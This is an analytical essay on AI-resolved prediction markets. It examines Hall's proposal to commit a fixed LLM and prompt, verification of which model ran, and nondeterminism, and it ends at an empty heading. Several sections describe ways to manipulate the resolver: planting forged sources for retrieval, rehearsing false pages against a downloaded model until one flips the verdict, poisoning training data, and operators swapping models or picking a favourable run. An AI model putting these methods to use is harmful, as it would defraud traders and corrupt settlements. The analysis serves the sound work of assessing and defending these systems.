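# Manipulating an LLM That Settles Prediction Markets: Corrupted Sources and Poisoned Training Data

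## How a language model settles a prediction market

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as elections and interest-rate decisions. The usual contract pays $1 if the answer to a yes/no question is yes and nothing if it is no. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 62 cents each pays $620 and receives either $1,000 or nothing. The price stays between zero and a dollar, and traders commonly read it as a probability. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives the standard reasoning, which is that anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to sell, and the price moves as they trade.

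The person or system that decides a prediction market's outcome is called its resolver, or "oracle" in the industry, and its decision determines who gets paid even when it is wrong. In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed using a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as the resolver in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The model and its instructions would be fixed before trading opens. Hall argued that an attacker would then have two main ways to steer the payout, corrupting the sources the model reads or poisoning the data it learns from, and that both are costly and uncertain. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how resolution works in practice.

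### Why the outcome needs a judge

Settling a prediction market is difficult partly for technical reasons. Polymarket is one of the largest prediction markets, with more than $33 billion in trading during 2025, according to Kota. It runs its contracts as small programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain by each repeating the same calculations. Such a program cannot look up a web page, because the computers might fetch different answers at different moments and then disagree about the ledger, so the outcome has to be supplied from outside the blockchain.

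The harder part is working out what the question meant. Hall's example is a contract on Venezuela's presidential election, which drew more than $6 million in trades. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Official information supported one answer, and a consensus of credible reporting supported the other. The market's title can't settle such a case. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, notes that Polymarket goes by the written rules, which name a source, set an end date and provide for edge cases, and that clarifications can be added to the rules after the market opens.

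### Staff, web pages and token holders

Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, has its employees settle markets. An operations team checks each outcome against sources named in advance in the contract, such as government statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust one company.

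A contract can also depend on what a single web page shows. Hall describes one on when a US government shutdown would end, to be settled by the date the Office of Personnel Management's website showed the government open again. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12th, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Such a rule leaves little to argue about, but it gives people a reason to tamper with the page, as someone allegedly did with an online map of the war in Ukraine.

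Polymarket relies on UMA, a protocol in which holders of a cryptocurrency token make the final decision on disputed outcomes. Once an event is over, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first challenge cancels the proposal, and the process restarts with a new one. If someone challenges the second proposal too, the two sides argue for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server, and token holders then vote for about two days. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter holds. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards, which stops them from copying one another, and UMA fines those who end up in the minority. According to UMA, the fine pushes people towards the correct outcome,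 though it actually rewards them for guessing what the other voters will choose.

Few questions reach a vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. A Polymarket spokeswoman said 0.2% of contracts trigger a vote, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Mint. The two figures measure different things, but such a gap would be expected if most disputes end with the second proposal. The markets that do reach a vote can be large. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes one with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, traders disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the vote settled the market as "no". Token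 holders may vote on questions they have bet on, which accounts for much of the resentment.

### One question through an LLM resolver

A hypothetical contract is titled "Will the Marlow Bay city council approve the new tram line by June 30, 2027?" Under its criteria, only a binding vote of the full council counts, not a committee's recommendation, and the resolver should consult the council's minutes and credible news reports. On June 24 the council votes 7 to 5 to approve the line, "subject to a financing review". Yes contracts are trading at 62 cents because nobody is sure how to interpret that condition.

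The resolver is an LLM, a program that takes in text and produces text a fragment at a time. Its output depends on the input and on the model's weights, an enormous collection of numbers set by training. The developer runs the program over a vast body of text, much of it from the public web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. After training, answering questions does not alter the weights, which stay the same unless someone changes them. If the Marlow Bay model finished training in 2026, its weights contain no record of a vote in June 2027. They do encode a command of English, a general idea of how councils work, and tendencies to rely on some kinds of source more than others.

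News of the vote therefore has to reach the model through retrieval, the step in which software searches for outside documents and adds them to the input. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes a system from Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains. A first module rewrites the market's question to make its dates explicit. A second finds relevant pages through a service such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini and downloads their full text, because the short excerpts that search services return leave out too much. A third reasons over the collected text and extracts an answer, keeping a written trace that people can audit. Kota's simpler system puts the question into a fixed search phrase, collects up to ten sources from the search engine Exa, discards anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date,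 and passes titles, web addresses, dates and highlighted passages to the model.

For Marlow Bay, the search might return the council's minutes, two reports from a local newspaper, a broadcaster's summary and a blog by residents who oppose the tram. The software places all of it in the model's input together with the prompt, the standing instructions on what to decide and how to format the answer. The model receives the market's rules, the minutes and the blog as one continuous text. Suppose it works through the criteria, concludes that a conditional approval is still a binding vote, and returns "yes". Software passes the verdict to the contract, which automatically pays $1 for each share on the side the model chose and nothing for the rest, so the buyer who paid $620 for yes shares collects $1,000.

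Text by strangers enters this process at two points. Some of it went into the training data months or years earlier and affected the model's weights. The rest comes in through the search, in the last days or hours before the market pays out.

### Hall's proposal and his claim

Hall objects to the older resolvers because people can manipulate them. A committee member might take a bribe, a large token holder might vote for their own bet, or a web page might change overnight. He proposes fixing the whole procedure in advance. Whoever creates the market names the exact model, down to a timestamped version, writes the exact prompt, and specifies the information sources the model may use. A cryptographic commitment to these choices goes on the blockchain, as a kind of fingerprint that would expose any later change. Traders can inspect the arrangement before they put any money in, and stay out if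 they dislike it. At the deadline, the committed model, which owns no tokens and has no position in the market, runs on the committed prompt, and its output determines who gets paid.

Hall writes that with the weights fixed, an adversary would have to corrupt the information sources or poison the training data long beforehand. He calls these "costly and uncertain attacks compared to bribing an oracle or editing a map". Either claim could be wrong without the other. The first is wrong if there is another way to manipulate the model. Hall doesn't estimate the cost of either attack or report an experiment with one, but his comparison requires only that they be costlier or less reliable than a bribe or a map edit. That is fairly easy to satisfy where one person with an editor's login can change the map.

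The comparison is also a little imprecise, since editing a map is itself a way of corrupting a source. Hall more or less concedes this when he says that adversaries could try to plant stories in news outlets named in a prompt, which he describes as another form of the map-editing problem. He says this would be expensive at a major outlet but potentially feasible at a smaller one. An LLM that reads a single obscure page is then hardly safer than a rule that names the page. He therefore advises drawing on diverse and redundant sources, so that no single one decides the outcome. He also concedes that an adversary with enough resources could try to bias a model's future judgments through its training data. But he argues that the attacker must act far ahead of the contract, at significant cost and with no assurance of a payoff, which he considers much harder than bribing a committee member.

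Hall also responds to the worry that models make mistakes. He argues that a resolver has to be predictable more than it has to be perfect, because traders who know which model will settle a market can learn its quirks and price them in. This seems right for those that anyone can discover by testing. It is much less reassuring if someone has planted a bias, because that person knows the direction of the bias and the people on the other side of the trade do not.

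He wants platforms to try LLMs on lower-stakes contracts first and build a track record. He expects people to keep deciding which models to trust and what to do about obviously wrong answers.

Hall's publisher, a16z crypto, belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in prediction markets. Hall works with the firm's research lab and also advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. In *Investing in Kalshi*, Immerman (2025) announced that a16z was co-leading Kalshi's latest financing and thanked colleagues from a16z Growth and a16z crypto for their part in it. Fortune (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen had backed 5c(c) Capital, a prediction-market fund whose other early backers include the chief executives of Kalshi and Polymarket. According to The Block's *A16z backs CFTC* (2026), a16z sent the US derivatives regulator a letter in May 2026 opposing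 state restrictions on prediction markets.

The a16z investment closest to Hall's subject is Gensyn, whose prediction platform, Delphi, lets AI models settle bets. The Block notes the connection in its headline, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Kalshi gains less directly because its own staff resolve its contracts. Hall's essay names neither company and carries the firm's usual notice that its views are not a16z's. The holdings are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make the argument wrong.

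### Accuracy when nobody interferes

An LLM resolver also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it, and its error rate depends heavily on the subject. Vass and colleagues ran their system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that each had more than $100,000 in trading. It matched the recorded resolution for 89.3% of outcomes, missing about 178. The match rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

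The pattern is consistent with the sources available to the model. A finished football game has official statistics and a dozen match reports that agree. The system struggled with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, a count journalists had no reason to publish, and with questions about which of two announcements came first. Vass and colleagues attributed much of this to the model's difficulty determining when a page was written relative to the event, and they found that stating the dates in the question helped. Chainlink sells oracles and was testing its own system, but it published the results for the weak categories as well as the strong one.

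Kota's results are lower. He took 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later, so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and gave three models the same retrieved evidence. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 82.4% right. A vote among the three, weighted by their stated confidence, got 83.4% right. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The vote must therefore have been right on only about 71% of the others, in a set where answering "no" to everything would have scored 59%. Kota recommends sending the questions without confident agreement to human arbitrators.

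Wen and colleagues took 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved and asked five LLMs with web access to decide each one under its rules. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final UMA outcome in 89.6% of the markets, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4%, and GPT-4o's search-preview variant in 71.4%. The better models were also consistent, with Qwen Max giving the same answer all three times in 96% of cases.

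These rates measure agreement with UMA, whose outcomes are what the losing traders in such markets complain about. A model that disagreed with the ruling on Zelensky's suit would have been marked wrong whether or not the ruling was correct. The sample may also have included easy cases. Wen and colleagues describe a typical disputed market as going from proposal to dispute to second proposal to resolution, and under UMA's procedure a market with that history never reaches the token holders. Some of the 259 were probably false alarms that a second proposer cleared up. The models were also told to use only information from before UMA's decision, but if a search returned a later page that reported the result, only that instruction kept them from using it.

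Current models are considerably stronger than the models in these three tests and would probably score better, at least on questions where the errors involved dates or counting. Better reasoning helps less when sources contradict each other or the question's wording supports two answers. When the case for yes is about as strong as the case for no, an attacker can presumably change the model's answer more easily than when a final score settles the question, although none of the tests included an attacker.

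### Who settles markets now

The big exchanges have not adopted Hall's design. Kalshi still uses its staff, and Polymarket still uses UMA, though it is rebuilding its underlying contracts. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported in October that the new version includes a component that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other data sources, and that new markets were tentatively scheduled to switch on November 2. That would make it easier to add a different resolver later, but the announcement did not name an LLM as an option. UMA has its own LLM system, OOTruthBot. Kota reports that it is about 90% accurate and costs roughly half a cent per resolution, which would clearly appeal to a platform with thousands of small markets.

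LLMs make the final decision on a few newer, smaller platforms. In a sponsored press release, Prophet (2026) announced a trial in May, using $10,000 of its own capital, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers jointly priced and then settled each market. The trial had no formal procedure for disputes. Prophet called the approach experimental and warned that the models might misinterpret an outcome.

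Delphi, which Gensyn launched in April 2026, is closer to what Hall described. The person who creates a market chooses in advance which AI model will settle it, and traders bet against one another. Gensyn does not claim that the model is infallible, but says that a bad settlement can be traced to a particular prompt, model and run. It also says that on one class of its markets, anyone can rerun the same call to check whether the verdict is the same.

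## What fixing the weights prevents and what it leaves open

An LLM resolver's verdict depends on four inputs. Writing it as a function makes it easier to see which of them an attacker can still reach once trading has started:

v = f(w, p, d, r)

The verdict, v, is "yes" or "no". The model's weights are w, and p is the prompt together with the market's rules. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of text, and the decoding settings, d, determine whether the software takes the most likely token or draws one at random. The last input, r, is the set of documents that retrieval returns.

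In Hall's proposal, the market's creator fixes the weights and the prompt before anyone trades. The creator could also fix the decoding settings. But most of the documents the model will read don't exist yet at that point. If the Marlow Bay contract opens in January 2027, nobody can fix the minutes of a council meeting that takes place in June.

| Input | When it can be fixed | What an attacker can still do after opening |
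|---|---|---|
| Weights | When the contract opens | Nothing, provided the named model is the one that runs |
| Prompt and rules | When the contract opens | Nothing, under the same condition |
| Decoding settings | When the contract opens | Pick a convenient run, if the creator left them open |
| Search procedure | When the contract opens, though the search company can still change its index and ranking | Try to get a page returned |
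| Documents | When the contract settles | Write, alter or suppress them |

Suppose a trader wants to change the outcome in May. Retraining the model would change w, and rewording the question would change p, so either change would be visible. Bribing the judge doesn't work because the function has no input for a bribe, or for who has bet on what. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* calls a resolver "credibly neutral" if its answer depends only on the truth and the state of the world, and never on the positions traders hold. Anyone who proposes an outcome on UMA fails that test, because they can look up the positions first. Gensyn claims that an LLM with committed weights and a fixed prompt comes close to passing it.

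That definition is narrower than it sounds, because Gensyn counts every trace of evidence about an event as part of the state of the world. That includes a forged news report as soon as someone publishes it, so a resolver that changes its answer because a trader planted the report would still be credibly neutral. Gensyn treats corrupted sources as a separate problem and defers its full treatment to a later post. Its result therefore supports what Hall says about bribes but neither supports nor weakens his claim about sources.

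### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, which converts a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single character of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

The creator of the Marlow Bay market downloads the model's weights and hashes them, then separately hashes a text file containing the prompt, the decoding settings and the search procedure. The creator writes both hashes to the blockchain along with the contract. The blockchain records when they arrived, so everyone can see that they came before the first trade. A cautious trader downloads the same weights, computes the hash and compares it with the published one. After the council votes, whoever runs the resolver has to use files that match the published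 hashes, and the trader can repeat the check.

Weight files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so practical systems usually split them into blocks. They hash each block, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one string remains, called a Merkle root. Someone with the file can then show that a particular block belongs to the committed file without handing over the rest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what an LLM computed, uses a Merkle root that anyone can recompute from a published model.

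The documents the model reads can also be fixed, but only when the market is settled. EigenAI, Eigen Labs' platform for verifiable LLM runs, lets the person requesting a run include a Merkle root (a single hash) of any outside documents the prompt refers to (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, *EigenAI*, 2026). This creates a permanent record of what the model read, which is useful in a dispute. By then, however, an attacker has had months to influence the text, and hashing a page doesn't check whether it is true.

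If someone planted a bias in the weights before the contract opened, committing to a hash of those weights preserves the bias, and every later check will confirm that the biased file matches the hash. The hash also doesn't show that anyone ran the file, so an operator could publish the hash of one model and take the verdict from another.

### A file and a version name

Whether traders can catch that operator depends on who has the weights. DeepSeek and Qwen publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can download the file, hash it and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and users send text and receive text back.

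The "timestamped model version" in Hall's essay for a16z crypto can identify a particular file if the model is open. If the model is hosted, the version is only a label. Committing to that label does not fix the weights, because the provider decides what runs when it receives a request with that label.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the main substitutes a provider could use: a smaller model from the same family, a version with its weights rounded to save memory, a model from another family, or one with extra training. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds a cheaper hidden prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, a cached answer to a similar request, and a shortened context that omits part of the input. Shortening the context could be serious for a resolver, since the missing part might be the council's minutes. All of these save the provider money, and Song says users can't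 detect any of them from the text alone if they happen rarely.

Outsiders can test a provider statistically by sending many prompts and comparing the replies with those from a local copy of the model, which requires having the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes substitution as hard to detect when only a small share of requests goes to the substitute model. Honest providers also choose their own temperatures, default prompts and software, usually without documenting them, so an unusual reply may reflect one of those choices rather than a substitution.

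A prediction market is about the worst case for this kind of audit, since only one request determines the payout. A provider could answer ten thousand test prompts with the right model and use a different model for the request that settles a $6 million contract, and the test averages would still look normal.

Most substitution would be done to save money, and a random drop in quality doesn't favour either side of a bet, so a deliberate change is more worrying. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that someone with access to the server could tamper with the model's reply and it would still read like a competent one. An engineer with that access could be bribed, much like the committee member Hall worries about. This would be a third way to manipulate the settlement, beyond the two he names, and fixing the weights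 prevents it only if outsiders can verify the run. Such a person may well be harder to recruit at a large AI company than on a small committee, but that is a reason to trust the company's internal security, not the commitment to fixed weights.

Developers also withdraw old hosted models as they release new ones, while contracts on elections can stay open for years. If the named version is withdrawn before the contract settles, someone has to choose a replacement. Nobody can hash the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a person who picks one later does so when the positions are public and may know which models would settle the contract as yes. Market operators can avoid this by naming an open-weight model as the fallback from the start, since a published file remains usable as long as somebody keeps a copy. They can also use hosted models only for contracts that end well before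 the model's retirement date.

### The same input, different answers

Even with the right model, the four inputs may not determine the verdict. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* made this its main objection to Hall's proposal. The losing side could run the same model on the same prompt and get the opposite answer, leaving no definitive result to audit the first one against.

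One cause is that many services deliberately draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A "temperature" setting controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token, and setting it to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time. Alternatively, the creator can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

The other cause, rounding, persists at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. In arithmetic that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the rounded total to 1,001. Bankless attributes the variation to calculations finishing in a different order each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) considers that explanation incomplete. Servers process requests from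 many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the software groups its additions. The same batch may well give the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests are in it.

These differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and everything the model writes afterward follows from the new token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several models and chips and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A resolver asked who won a football match would almost always give the same answer, but it might not for the kind of contract people dispute, such as one that depends on whether approval "subject to a financing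 review" counts as approval.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy over a whole test differed by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero. In Wen and colleagues' test, even Qwen Max changed its answer between runs on about one in 25 disputed markets. On those markets, the answer from a single run would have depended partly on luck.

An operator who runs the model several times before publishing a result may be a bigger problem than the loser who reruns it afterwards, which is Bankless's concern. If the Marlow Bay model returns yes in 80% of runs, an operator who wants a no has an 89% chance of getting at least one in ten runs, and can publish it. The published run would be real, with the committed weights and prompt. Preventing this requires either a computation that always gives the same result or a seed that the operator doesn't choose.

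### Proving which model ran

The most direct check is to run the model again. EigenAI tries to make the results reproducible by fixing everything that affects the arithmetic. Each request specifies the software package, the type of GPU (the chip that does the calculations), the driver version, the decoding settings and the seed. Custom software adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Eigen Labs claims that two runs then match to the last bit, and Bankless relays the company's report of a 100% match across 10,000 test runs with little loss of speed. These figures are the vendor's own, and the guarantee holds only between machines with the same type of GPU.

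A result published by EigenAI's operator stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. After a full challenge, a committee of verifiers reruns the request on secure hardware and votes on whether the output is identical. If verifiers with two thirds of the voting weight agree that it is, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses a deposit, and the majority's output replaces the original. Each verifier's vote is weighted by how much cryptocurrency it has staked, so Alves and colleagues have to assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the stake.

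This brings back a form of token vote, though on a much easier question than UMA's. Voters compare two files instead of interpreting the word "suit". If the documents are public, any trader with the right GPU can do the same and show that the committee lied, though that wouldn't by itself get the money back.

In *Introducing Judge*, Gensyn makes the stronger claim that its software gives bit-identical results across different devices. When two providers disagree, its dispute system, Verde, finds the exact operation where their calculations diverge, so a referee with modest hardware can settle the dispute. This is also a vendor's account, and Song points out that Verde needs at least one honest participant.

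A looser check doesn't require identical results. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) saves a compact record of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a verifier with the weights tests whether a fresh calculation comes close enough. The check works across types of GPU, and in tests it was faster than the original run and made no errors. It should catch an operator who uses a different model, but one who picks the most convenient of ten runs would presumably pass, because each is a real run of the right model.

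All of these methods require the verifier to have the weights. A company that wants to keep them secret can instead use secure hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer, so a remote user can check what started running. This slows the model only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a figure under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a large one.

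Users then depend on the chip maker's keys and firmware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also observes that designers have achieved these low overheads partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. That may be acceptable against a remote attacker, but a resolver's operator may have physical access to the machine and a financial stake in the outcome.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust either the operator or the chip. The operator produces a file showing that a model with the committed weights generated a given output from a given input, and anyone can check the file without rerunning the model. Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

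In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, one H100 processes about 110 tokens per second, a proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The proof hides the weights, so a company could use it for a closed model. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

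The other limits matter more for a resolver. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, about the length of one news article. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and ordinary servers don't run that version. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's first choice at every token. Anthropic has not announced any plan to add the proofs to its commercial service.

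Sable fits the problem better, at least for open models. It proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. A sequence of 16,384 tokens, enough for about ten short articles, took 398 seconds, or about 28 cents at the same rate. The proof covers every token of the reply, and any random draws come from a seed the operator didn't choose, so the operator can't run the model repeatedly and pick the result it prefers. Solberg also relies on whole-number arithmetic, and his version of the Qwen model matched the original's token choice in only 86.3% of positions. On two later Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A market could avoid the mismatch by naming the whole-number version as its judge from the start, though that version would be slightly less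 accurate.

Song's FlashProve-Next takes the opposite approach by checking random samples of the calculation that a normal server performed, without revealing the weights. This is attractive for commercial services, but at the default settings a provider could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. Song designed those settings to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, whereas a provider can change a verdict by replacing one token.

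A few cents or a second GPU is now enough to verify which model ran if the model is open, but traders still have to rely on the provider's word for the leading closed models.

### Rehearsing against a fixed judge

Committing to a model and prompt in advance makes a resolver easy to verify, but it also lets an attacker practise. Anyone can download the model, give it the prompt and the documents already online, then add a draft of a false page to see how the output changes. The attacker loses almost nothing if a draft fails, and with an open model nobody else learns of the attempt. An attacker can't privately test a hundred drafts on a copy of a human committee before it makes the real decision.

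Suppose the attacker writes ten drafts, each with an independent 10% chance of flipping the Marlow Bay verdict from yes to no. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one works is about 65%. With 22 drafts, that chance rises to about 90%. The attacker also learns which draft works and can discard the rest. If none works, the attacker can drop the plan before placing a bet.

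Assuming the drafts are independent is generous to the attacker, because they all face the same model and the same opposing evidence. If half of all such markets are immune to anything the attacker writes, and each draft has a 20% chance in the other half, the average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success in ten drafts falls to about 45%. But an attacker who reads the model's reasoning after each failure can improve the next draft, which raises that chance.

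A rehearsal shows what the model does with a page that is in front of it, but not whether the search will return that page, which the attacker can't fully test without publishing. Genuine reports may also appear between the rehearsal and the deadline. Testing late reduces this risk and leaves other people less time to notice the page. If the model's output varies between runs, the attacker has to test each draft several times to find one that works reliably. Bit-exact software of the kind EigenAI and Gensyn offer answers Bankless's objection, but it also removes the need for these repeated tests and makes the rehearsal more accurate.

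*The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications by Vitalik*, from Ben's Bites, summarises Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's view that openness makes cryptographic software secure but makes an AI model more vulnerable. In September 2025, ForkLog reported his prediction that if an AI allocated funding, people would put instructions to send them the money in as many places as they could.

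Hall sees the same predictability as an advantage, and it is one for honest traders. They can run the Marlow Bay resolver on invented minutes in January to find out how it treats a conditional approval. If it reliably counts one as a yes, the price will reflect that, and traders won't have to guess how a committee would decide. Testing also helps whoever writes the rules, since they can rewrite a prompt that gives strange answers before the market opens.

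But the benefit depends on traders and the attacker knowing the same things. Everyone can learn how the model treats conditional approvals, while only the attacker knows that a particular page will appear on June 29 and that the model accepts it. Honest traders know w, p and d but have to estimate r, part of which the attacker is writing. The traders' confidence also helps the attacker slightly, because it makes contracts on the side they consider unlikely cheap.

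A dispute process could in principle catch a wrong verdict produced by a rehearsed attack, but Gensyn's version would make that verdict harder to reverse. Gensyn proposes letting token holders overturn the LLM only by a supermajority, and calculates the best threshold as one minus the model's error rate. At a 5% error rate, overturning a verdict would require 95% of the vote. This protects correct verdicts very well, but it also lets anyone with slightly more than 5% of the tokens block the reversal of a wrong one.

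Gensyn measures vulnerability as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, where ε is the error rate and α the threshold. With an error rate of 5% and a threshold of 95%, it comes to just under 5%. The calculation takes the error rate as given, and Gensyn suggests measuring it on old, resolved questions. If an attacker has rehearsed and the page gets through, the relevant error rate might be closer to 65%. The formula then gives about 62%, worse than the 50% Gensyn derives for a simple majority vote with no neutral judge. Gensyn warns that predictable errors make a resolver cheap to attack in advance. It also notes that it helps if a model's mistakes are spread over many possible answers, but a yes/no contract has only one wrong answer.

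The creator could make rehearsal harder by publishing only a hash of the prompt and revealing the text at settlement. The creator would have to add random characters to the prompt before hashing it, so that nobody could find it by hashing likely guesses. But traders would have to bet without knowing the judge's instructions, which gives up most of the transparency Hall wants, and only people who had seen the prompt could rehearse. Drawing the seed at random after the evidence is collected seems less damaging, because traders could still inspect everything else. An attacker would then need a page that works under most seeds, but in close cases the payout would depend partly on the draw.

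## How far several sources or several models limit one attacker

To counter planted pages, Hall proposes having the model read many sources, so that no single one decides the outcome. A page that worked in rehearsal then has to outweigh everything else the search returns. The difficulty depends on how the resolver combines the documents, and for some methods we can prove a limit on what one attacker can do.

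### A bound from source weights

*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, proposes the simplest limit, which is to use an LLM's probability estimate as the reference price for a derivative (a contract whose value follows another price). The post cites a failed attempt in September 2024 to profit from a derivative by pushing down an election price on Polymarket.

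Suppose the model gives source j a weight w_j, with all the weights adding up to 1, and that source j alone would put the probability of "yes" at p_j. The model's overall estimate is the weighted average:

P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n

An attacker who controls source i can change p_i to some other value, p_i′. The other terms stay the same and cancel, so the change in the estimate is

|P − P′| = w_i |p_i − p_i′| ≤ w_i

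The last step holds because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Corrupting a source therefore moves the estimate by at most that source's weight, which is 1/n if all n sources count equally. An attacker who corrupts several sources can move it by at most the sum of their weights.

Suppose the Marlow Bay council had rejected the tram line, and the resolver reads five sources with a weight of 0.2 each. Every source puts the probability of approval at 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1 and the market should settle as "no". If an attacker corrupts one source so that it gives 1.0, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The market settles as "yes" only if the estimate is above 0.5. Corrupting two sources raises it to 0.46 and corrupting three raises it to 0.64, so the attacker needs three.

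| Sources corrupted to 1.0 | Estimate if honest sources are at 0.1 | Estimate if honest sources are at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Two | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column matters more for settlement than for a derivative. A small change in a reference price costs traders a small amount, but a prediction market pays everything to one side, so a move from 0.40 to 0.52 reverses the whole payout. The bound holds in both columns, but it doesn't help much when the honest evidence is already close to the threshold, as it tends to be in disputed markets. Even with twenty equally weighted sources at 0.4, the attacker would need to corrupt only four to reverse the outcome.

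### Weights the attacker can move

An LLM reads all the documents as one text, and how much each one counts depends on what they all contain, not on a stored list of weights. Suppose one of the five Marlow Bay pages is a forgery that looks like the council's official minutes. The model has learned to give official records more weight, so this page gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. The estimate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, the same as when the attacker corrupted three equally weighted sources.

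The bound still holds, since the estimate moved by 0.54, less than the page's weight of 0.6. But a trader who assumed that each of the five sources could move the result by at most 0.2 would have badly underestimated the page's effect. The attacker influenced the page's weight by choosing what the page looked like.

A planted page can also make the model give less weight to honest ones. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, describe an earlier attack, CorruptRAG, whose planted text leads the model to treat the correct answer as out of date. A few ordinary falsehoods can also be enough. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found that one corrupted passage fooled a small Llama model in 35.7% of cases and three did so in 72.0%.

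So the bound is useful only if the attacker can't change the weights. A market's creator could arrange this by naming the outlets in advance, giving each a fixed weight, and having software calculate the average. The forum post suggests a list of permitted sources and TLSNotary, a tool for certifying that data came from a particular website. That would exclude forged minutes on an impostor site, but not false minutes posted by someone who had broken into the council's own site.

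The security here comes from trusting the listed sources, as one reader of the post pointed out. The reader objected that nobody would then need an LLM, but somebody still has to decide whether approval "subject to a financing review" counts as approval, and a list of outlets can't do that.

Another theorem in the post needs no explicit weights. It treats the LLM as updating a probability as signals arrive, and shows that a false signal has little expected effect if enough others follow it and all of them are independent given the true outcome. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't see the other signals while preparing the false one. It therefore doesn't cover the attacker of most concern for a committed model, one who downloads the model and tests the attack with the documents already online.

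### Separate readings and a vote

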